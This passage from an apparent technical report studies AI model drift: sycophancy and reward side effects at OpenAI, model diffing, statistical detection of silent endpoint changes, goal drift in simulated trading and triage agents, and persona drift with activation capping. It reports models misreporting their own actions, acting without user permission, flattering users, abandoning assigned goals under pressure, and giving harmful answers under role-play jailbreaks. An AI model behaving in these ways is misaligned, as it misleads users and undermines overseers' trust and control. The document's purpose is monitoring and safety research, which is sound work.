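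This difference also affects rollback after release. OpenAI could undo most of the April change by restoring an earlier version because the damage was confined to the model it had just released. By the time OpenAI understood why its models mentioned goblins, the mentions were already in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Restoring an older version of GPT-5.4 would not have fixed GPT-5.5, which had no earlier release to return to. Going back to a different model would have meant giving up everything else that was new in GPT-5.5.

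The slowness of the change only partly explains the delay. OpenAI had measured the 175% rise in November and decided that it did not matter much. That was a fair judgment of its effect on users. But an unexplained habit is also evidence that a reward is having an unintended effect, and the same reward might have encouraged a more harmful habit. Developers should not decide whether to look for the cause based only on the severity of the symptom.

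### How good the remedies are

After the April incident, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It has since cancelled a release on such grounds. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company abandoned a model planned for October 2026 because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled it even though it had improved in other respects, including being less likely to give up on tasks.

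The cancellation is good evidence that behaviour can now stop a release at OpenAI. The harder half of the promise was to block a launch on testers' impressions even when the measurements look good. The cancellation does not test this, because *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. A repeat of April 2025, when users were happy but testers were uneasy, would test it.

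OpenAI not only added an evaluation for sycophancy but also trained against it. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which it released about 100 days after the rollback. On a fixed set of prompts, the score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

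The results from real traffic are more convincing than those from fixed prompts. If the model was trained and tested with similar scores, part of its improvement on fixed prompts may have come from getting better at satisfying the scorer, much as the April model was good at earning thumbs-up clicks. The figures also imply that the version of GPT-4o in use until August still flattered free users about three times as often as GPT-5 did.

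The pressure that contributed to the problem remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. A sycophancy evaluation is most useful in this situation, provided that a bad result can still delay a popular update.

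To reduce the goblin mentions, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data containing creature words. Removing the reward addresses the cause, but the filter is also needed because the reused responses remain in the data. The filter can delete a sensible answer about pigeons, and it misses equally forced metaphors about wizards. OpenAI's account gives no mention rates for a model trained after both changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

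For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI also used an instruction to suppress the habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction like this takes minutes to add and is easy to remove, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the creatures back. But it works only where the developer includes it, and Arena, which did not, continued to see goblins. OpenAI says that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in training. Suppression is fine as a stopgap, but it hides the symptom from anyone who monitors the product, so engineers should keep measuring the model without the instruction.

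### Looking for changes that nobody predicted

People can only write an evaluation for behaviour that someone has thought of. This does not excuse the April release, because plenty of people had thought of sycophancy. It is a much better excuse for the goblins, because no sensible list of behaviours to test would have included "the model mentions goblins", and a list of every odd habit would be endless. A more general entry, "a style reward makes an irrelevant word more common", would still have been specific enough to test, because a computer can count every word in the outputs of two versions and report the largest increases.

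Such a count needs a manageable number of responses. If a word appears in one response in 10,000 and its frequency rises by 175%, detecting the change takes about 96,000 responses from each version, by the same calculation as for the Claude faults. That assumes someone has already chosen the word. Checking 50,000 words at once without many false alarms requires a significance threshold 50,000 times stricter, which raises the number to about 400,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily collect that many, but an outside tester would find it expensive. Counting words would also be a poor way to find flattery, which can take many forms.

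Comparing two models to find unforeseen differences is called model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show programmers which lines of code have changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that compares the models' internal activity. It breaks this activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and separates those both models share from those only one has. Researchers then suppress or amplify a feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

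In all five attempts, the method found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was absent from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suppressing it allowed Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The method also found a feature for "American exceptionalism" in Llama in four of five attempts, but suppressing that one had no notable effect, so the evidence that it matters in normal use is weaker.

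Anthropic suggests that a tool like this might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release, but that is far from certain. A single comparison can produce thousands of features, most of them unimportant, and someone has to decide which to investigate. The previous version of GPT-4o was also sycophantic, so the April update may have strengthened a feature that both versions shared. A search for features unique to the new version could miss that. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind the tool, presents it more cautiously, as a first step that must be followed by other tests. Anthropic had not yet applied it to its most capable models.

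*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two other ways to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. One subtracts the old weights from the new and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. The other generates text by exaggerating the differences between the two models' predictions, which should bring out what the fine-tuning added. The paper reports that the changes from fine-tuning are concentrated enough for the weight comparison to isolate an implanted behaviour. The changes may well be less concentrated in an update that combines many of them, like the one in April 2025.

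AI agents can also compare the two models by questioning both and looking for differences. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a test on a model that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour. The agents found real differences from the original model but not the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the altered model rather than the agents. Even so, a developer faces the same difficulty with a real update, because nobody knows which difference is important.

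OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has a candidate model write the next response. The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether a type of error would become more or less common 92% of the time, and that it uncovered hidden misbehaviour. The size of a change is harder to predict than its direction, and launch decisions often depend on the size.

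This approach is well suited to detecting goblin mentions, because real conversations contain the jokes and long exchanges that the short prompts lacked. It is less suited to problems that build up over many turns, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. It therefore can't show whether a candidate model would gradually encourage a user's delusion.

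## Detecting unannounced changes in a model from outside

Developers can search their own training records and servers for the cause of a change, but customers see only what an endpoint returns. The model's name can stay the same while the provider replaces the weights, edits a hidden system prompt or moves the model to other hardware. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such changes that customers can run, the cheapest of which costs cents a year.

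### The prime number study of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June version's responses averaged four characters, usually just "[No]", compared with 638 for the March version. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

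The first version of the study reported an even larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 numbers, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% even if it could not test whether a number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". In their view, GPT-4 had never been able to identify primes, and only its usual guess had changed.

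Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and accuracy on the larger set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June result supports the objection, because that version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two shares it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, total 98.7%.) The March result may not reflect real ability either. The composite numbers were a random sample from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A rule that labels those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which would explain why the March version did so badly on their test.

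A model's capabilities are what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while developers regularly change behaviour through fine-tuning. To show that a model has lost a capability, a tester has to try many prompts and find that none works. Chen and colleagues tried two, one with a request for step-by-step reasoning and one without. The request raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version scored 51% with both prompts. A useful prompt had stopped working, so a different one might still have worked.

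A change of behaviour can be just as disruptive for a customer. In the study's programming test, the June version of GPT-4 more often added text around its code, and the test counted this as a failure because the output no longer ran unedited. The code itself may have been as good as before, but software that ran the output directly would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and see unstable behaviour as an obstacle to building products on rented models.

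OpenAI had given the March and June versions different names, so Chen and colleagues knew which model they were testing. A change is harder to notice when the name stays the same.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text, one from the endpoint and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. It compares them using the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that the Toronto researchers used to compare patients. Here the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they match.

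The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The simulated changes included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a different model would have. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that alters the output.

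Each audit cost less than a dollar. That is cheap for a single check, but an hourly check of many endpoints would be expensive.

### One letter in, one token out

Some endpoints return the natural logarithms of the highest token probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the chosen token. A probability of 50% becomes −0.69. These numbers provide much more information than the chosen token alone because they show how likely each of the top tokens was.

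Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a very short test:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities that come back. Depending on the provider, there are between 5 and 20.
2. Do this N times, and another N times at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one reply, give it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.
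4. Average each token's log probabilities for each date and calculate

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates. S is rarely 0, because identical requests return slightly different values even when nothing has changed. A permutation test therefore randomly reshuffles the replies between the two dates, as the hospital test reshuffled patients. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

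Suppose an endpoint returns only two tokens, and a customer sends three requests on Monday and three on Friday.

| Token | Monday | Friday | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 (average −0.50) | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58 (average −0.60) | 0.10 |
| "Hello" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22 (average −1.20) | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98 (average −1.00) | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. The probability of "It" has fallen from about 61% to 55%, and that of "Hello" has risen from 30% to 37%.

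There are 20 ways to split six replies into two groups of three. Only two of them give an S of 0.15 or more: the real split, and the same split with the days exchanged. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, which is not significant at the usual 5% level even though the two days' replies do not overlap. Three replies a day are too few to reach that level. With ten a day there are 184,756 splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

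### A benchmark of small changes

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one example per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights and scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.

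| Method | AUROC | Tokens per test (input and output) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the error ranges overlap, but the price difference is very large. The yearly costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A test uses ten replies per prompt on each side, so collecting a fresh set every hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

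Model equality testing did poorly partly because most of the changes in the benchmark are much smaller than those the method was designed to detect. It became reliable only when a copy had lost about half its weights, whereas log-probability tracking could detect the loss of one in a thousand. All three methods had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning.

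Few endpoints return the log probabilities that the better method needs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded did so. Providers can also obstruct the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own endpoints.

### Why hourly tests need a strict threshold

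At a significance level of 5%, a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A customer who runs it every hour for a year can expect

24 × 365 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms from a single endpoint. In *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers applied an uncorrected test after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another.

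The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For hourly tests over a year, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 8,760, or about 0.000006. A permutation test with ten replies on each side cannot reach that threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. Larger samples avoid this problem, but *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the correction often makes detectors less sensitive to real drift.

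For real endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the p-value with a much stricter rule. They sent one request an hour and compared each set of 24 replies with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the returned tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the two-token example, with an S of 0.15, would not have been reported.

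This rule makes the method much less sensitive than it was on the benchmark. It also compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss slow drift like the spread of the goblins.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares each new sample with a fixed baseline and adds up the evidence in a way that keeps repeated testing from inflating the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. If the evidence grows twentyfold, the assumption that nothing has changed therefore becomes hard to defend, regardless of how many tests were run.

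The Stability Monitor system needs 800 short requests for each sample. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and quantisation at the next sample. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 samples to detect. With hourly samples, that is less than a day, a reasonable delay in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

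Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Their threshold was strict, so they probably missed many smaller changes.

Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models. A provider can change the precision, the serving software or the hardware without changing the published files. Customers might still expect these models to be the most stable, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

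The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were new models, how many were routine maintenance and how many were false alarms.

A company that builds on a rented model could easily have listed "the provider changes the model without notice" as a failure mode, especially after the 2023 study. This failure mode is also specific enough to test for. With 24 hourly replies from before the change and 24 from after, a sudden change should become visible within about a day, far sooner than most of the failures in earlier sections. If the provider refused to explain the change, the customer would still have to find out what it meant.

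### Inputs on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make a single token of text almost as informative as log probabilities. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied.

A model first gives each token i a raw score zᵢ and then converts the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

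pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature magnifies differences between scores. Suppose a small change to a model raises one token's score by 0.01. The table shows how that token's probability changes if its score was tied with that of the only other candidate, and if it was already 2 higher.

| Temperature | Tied before the change | Ahead by 2 before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% becomes 50.2% | 88.1% becomes 88.2% |
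| 0.01 | 50% becomes 73.1% | Stays at practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% becomes 99.995% | Stays at practically 100% |

At a temperature of 1, detecting the change with either prompt would take an enormous number of requests. At 0.001, the untied prompt is useless, but a few requests are enough with the tied prompt, because a token that appeared half the time now appears every time.

The paper proves that this holds generally. It measures how easy a small change is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

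SNR² = (1/T²) × hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

The vector h is the direction in which the weights change, and the matrix J describes how strongly each token's score responds to each weight. The matrix Σ, which here is not a sum, describes how much the model's choice of token varies. As T approaches 0, the theorem gives two outcomes:

- if a single token has the highest score, SNR² approaches 0
- if two or more tokens share the highest score, SNR² grows without limit for almost every direction h

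With only two tokens, the formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

where p is the probability of one token and d is the rate at which the change widens the gap between the two scores. At a tie, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so halving the temperature quadruples SNR² and cuts the number of requests needed to a quarter. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than 1/T² grows.

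Exact ties should almost never occur, since the scores could in principle take any value. In practice, computers round the scores, and small variations between runs can tip a near-tie either way. The first step is therefore to send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. The next is to sample each border input 50 times as a reference. A later check for changes involves sending five border inputs three times each.

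The researchers measure how far the tokens' shares have moved and average this over the five prompts. Reporting a change whenever a token from the reference fails to appear would cause too many false alarms, because three replies to an evenly tied prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time. On an extended version of TinyChange, their method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, cost $67 and reached 0.88.

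Border inputs were common. The researchers searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts and some extra effort for reasoning models, the share rose to 78%. The method therefore works on far more endpoints than log-probability tracking, but more than a fifth still have no known border input.

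Continuous monitoring covered a separate, earlier group of 53 endpoints, which were checked daily for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, a shift counted only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four days itself. Eight endpoints changed. One change matched an entry in the changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. This is the best evidence that the method finds real changes outside the laboratory, although customers could have learned of this one from the changelog. The causes of the other seven are unconfirmed.

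### Changed does not mean worse

All these tests detect differences without measuring quality. Gao and colleagues compared the measured distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming tasks. The distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.392). In several cases two endpoints were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both were wrong in different ways.

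Some detected changes are almost certainly harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. In December 2025, the provider Parasail gave Leshin and colleagues a rare confirmation of a change, explaining that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Such a switch may or may not affect the answers a customer cares about.

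The tests can also miss a drop in quality. For example, a provider could make answers shorter without changing the first token. A fault that affects few requests is even harder to detect. The routing fault of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a monitor that sent one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days.

Information from the provider may not be enough to show whether a model has changed in a way that matters. OpenAI has returned a code called system_fingerprint with some answers, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using the same prompt and settings. Each of the six model names returned between 37 and 223 different codes, including names with a fixed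 date, which customers usually take to mean a fixed model. The codes may often reflect differences between servers that do not affect quality, which makes them useless for deciding whether an alarm is important.

### What to do after an alarm

A customer can work through the possibilities in order of cost:

1. **Repeat the test over several days.** If the alarm disappears, it was probably chance or a temporary fault. If it keeps returning, the endpoint may simply be unstable. In November 2025, nearly every sample from DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 set off Stability Monitor, while the endpoint of Moonshot, which developed the model, remained stable. Moving to a steadier provider would help more than investigating each alarm.
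2. **Rule out changes on the customer's side.** A colleague may have edited the system prompt or updated the software that sends the requests. The provider's changelog and status page are also worth reading at this point.
3. **Run an evaluation on the customer's own tasks and compare it with results from before the alarm.** This is the step that shows whether quality has fallen, and it is possible only if someone saved the earlier results. The refund shop with 500 test questions and a score of 96% is well prepared. By the formula used for the Claude faults, it takes about 280 questions per version to detect a fall to 90%. The evaluation should also check the format of the answers, since that is what broke in the 2023 programming test.
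4. **If the score has fallen, try other prompts.** A new prompt that restores the old score shows that the behaviour has changed but the capability remains, and the customer can keep using the model. If no prompt helps, the customer needs a rollback or another model.

A customer who buys access through a reseller should also compare the reseller's model with the developer's own endpoint, because the reseller may have substituted a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this by asking models to pick a letter, number or colour, since different models favour different answers. A check takes 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. A difference does not prove substitution, because a hidden system prompt can also change which answers a model favours. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out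 that such a test covers only the samples it compares, and a dishonest reseller could pass by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model.

If the evaluation shows no loss of quality, the customer can record the date and take a new baseline. Safety tests still need repeating, because a model that answers refund questions as well as before may have become easier to attack. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that an audit applies only to the configuration the auditor examined.

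## Drift within a long conversation or task

In the earlier cases of drift, something outside the conversation changed, such as the patients, the serving software or the training. A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation while its weights and software stay the same, because what the model writes becomes part of the context for its next reply.

Suppose the refund shop's assistant wrongly grants an exception early in a long conversation. That reply stays in the context as an example of how the assistant answers, which makes a second exception more likely. Soon the context contains more exceptions than refusals. The next customer starts a new conversation and gets the correct answer. The shop's 500 test questions would not reveal the problem because the staff also ask each one in a new conversation.

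### Pressure on a simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. The system prompt gives an AI agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents three months, the agent looks at new share prices and buys or sells. One group of shares suits this goal and the other suits the competing goal of maximising profit, so the agent's trades show which goal it is pursuing.

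The researchers compared four situations:

1. The agent trades without any pressure.
2. Emails and news articles argue for the competing goal, though they never order the agent to change. Once it starts to drift, further articles praise the new direction.
3. The system prompt tells the agent to pursue the competing goal first and to return to its main goal when the fund reaches a certain size.
4. The agent has to switch goals in this way and also comes under pressure.

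Let φ be the proportion of the available money that the agent invests in line with its main goal. The drift score is φ in a run without pressure minus φ in the test run, so values of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.2. A second score covers inaction, where the agent keeps unsuitable shares that it should have sold after a switch.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure alone produced drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human manager told to maximise profits might still listen to investors who complain about pollution.

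Switching goals was harder, even with the stricter prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the competing goal for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, but it kept a few shares it should have sold in the hardest runs. The agents generally drifted more through inaction than through wrong purchases.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. They first replaced the early quarters with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower than in the original runs, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. Next they kept the early quarters but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

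The second test is less convincing than the first. An agent that copies random strings doesn't trade, so it receives the maximum drift score even though it is not pursuing another goal. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

### Taking over a weaker model's drift

If agents copy the behaviour in their context, a good model should do worse when it continues a bad model's record. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models in the same simulated fund. They measured drift by

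GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in shares that suit the goal, M is the money in shares that suit the competing goal, and T is the total. Suppose the goal is profit and a fund of $100 million has $70 million in profitable shares, $20 million in low-emission shares and $10 million in cash. Then

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 20) / 100 = 0.25

A fund entirely in profitable shares scores 0, and one entirely in low-emission shares scores 1. This score is based on the current portfolio rather than on all investments since the start of the test, as the original score was, so an agent that corrects itself can get back to 0.

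When the newer models managed the fund from the start, they stayed close to 0 through 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. Each newer model then picked up from the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and managed the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

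In a harder test, the models continued a record in which GPT-4o mini had pursued the competing goal for 32 quarters and was then supposed to switch back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0 within ten quarters. Most of the others invested each new budget correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited.

That failure is milder than it may look from the scores. A model that inherits $300 million of unsuitable shares and then invests $100 million correctly every quarter would score 300/400, or 0.75, after one quarter and still score 300/1,300, or 0.23, after ten. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their system prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. When they left that requirement out of the prompt in the first takeover test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered consistently, but most other models did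 only slightly worse or about the same.

Every model that took over under pressure started from the same GPT-4o mini record, so a different record might have affected the models differently. Still, in real products one model often continues another's work. For instance, Anthropic's classifier passes some requests to an older model, so a conversation could contain replies from both models.

Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring agents' contexts closely when several agents work on a long task. Restarting the context would be a more direct countermeasure, with the new model given the goal and the current portfolio but not the old transcript. Neither stock-trading study tested this, but it should work if the drift persists because of the transcript. The new model would still have to sell the unsuitable shares already in the portfolio.

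### Triage and obedience to the system prompt

Menon and colleagues also tried a hospital version, in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Under the system prompt, the agent must put insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of waiting patients push it to put the most seriously ill first. The drift score is the fraction of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient is ahead. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in the queue and the other is last, two pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 0.5.

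Most of the newer models again resisted pressure, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, the models recovered much better than in the fund test, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the hospital test used only five runs per experiment. The hospital test also shows that a drift score measures obedience rather than good conduct, since an agent that treats the sickest patient first scores badly even though many doctors would prefer that approach.

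A developer can't use a quick test of obedience to the system prompt in place of a long simulation, because the models that obey most strictly aren't always the ones that drift least. To compare obedience with drift, Menon and colleagues told agents to pursue profit in the system prompt and to keep emissions low in the user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had been among the worst at recovering from an inherited record. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user, yet they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several tests.

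### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot can also drift when it has no task to complete. In persona drift, it gradually stops behaving like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be and takes on another character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the normal assistant from other characters:

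1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, with five system prompts for each role and 240 questions for all of them.
2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another model judged which answers were really in character. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one list of numbers per role.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self.
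5. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the normal answers.

The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position on the axis is the projection of its current activations onto it, and a high value means the model is close to its normal character. A standard statistical method for finding the main difference among the roles gave a similar direction in all three models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other.

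The researchers also changed the activations directly. They asked Qwen to play an economist and then asked where it came from. Normally it named its developer, but when they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. This supports the idea that the direction affects which character the model adopts better than a correlation would.

Lu and colleagues tested which conversations cause drift by having other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their normal character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about whether the AI is conscious. In one of these, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

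The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Part of persona drift is thus a response to changing input, and a model that received an ordinary request might well return to normal. In one conversation, Qwen had adopted the role of a dealer in inside information. Its position recovered after several requests for plain explanations, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. But users write their messages in reply to the model, so each can gradually push the other further.

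A model becomes more likely to give harmful answers as it moves away from its normal character. The researchers put Qwen and the other models into various roles and then asked them a harmful question. The further a model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its next answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

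### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues' countermeasure, activation capping, stops the position from falling below a chosen minimum τ. It changes the activations h of a layer as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 4, the minimum of −6 and 0 is −6, so the formula adds 6 × v, which raises the position to 10 and leaves h unchanged in every other direction.

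The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of all the positions they had recorded for normal and role-playing answers, a value close to the average for normal answers. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly.

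A 60% reduction is a good result for a change as simple as capping, but considerable risk remains. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so the reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of tests they used to measure the result, which tends to make it look better.

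The 60% figure covers deliberate attacks, not conversations that drift by themselves. The evidence for the latter is a few replayed conversations. Given the same user messages, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the worried family's relative, and the capped Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress it had missed before. Real users would have reacted to the different answers, so the replays can't show how the conversations would have continued. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which customers using an endpoint don't have.

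### Does drift keep growing?

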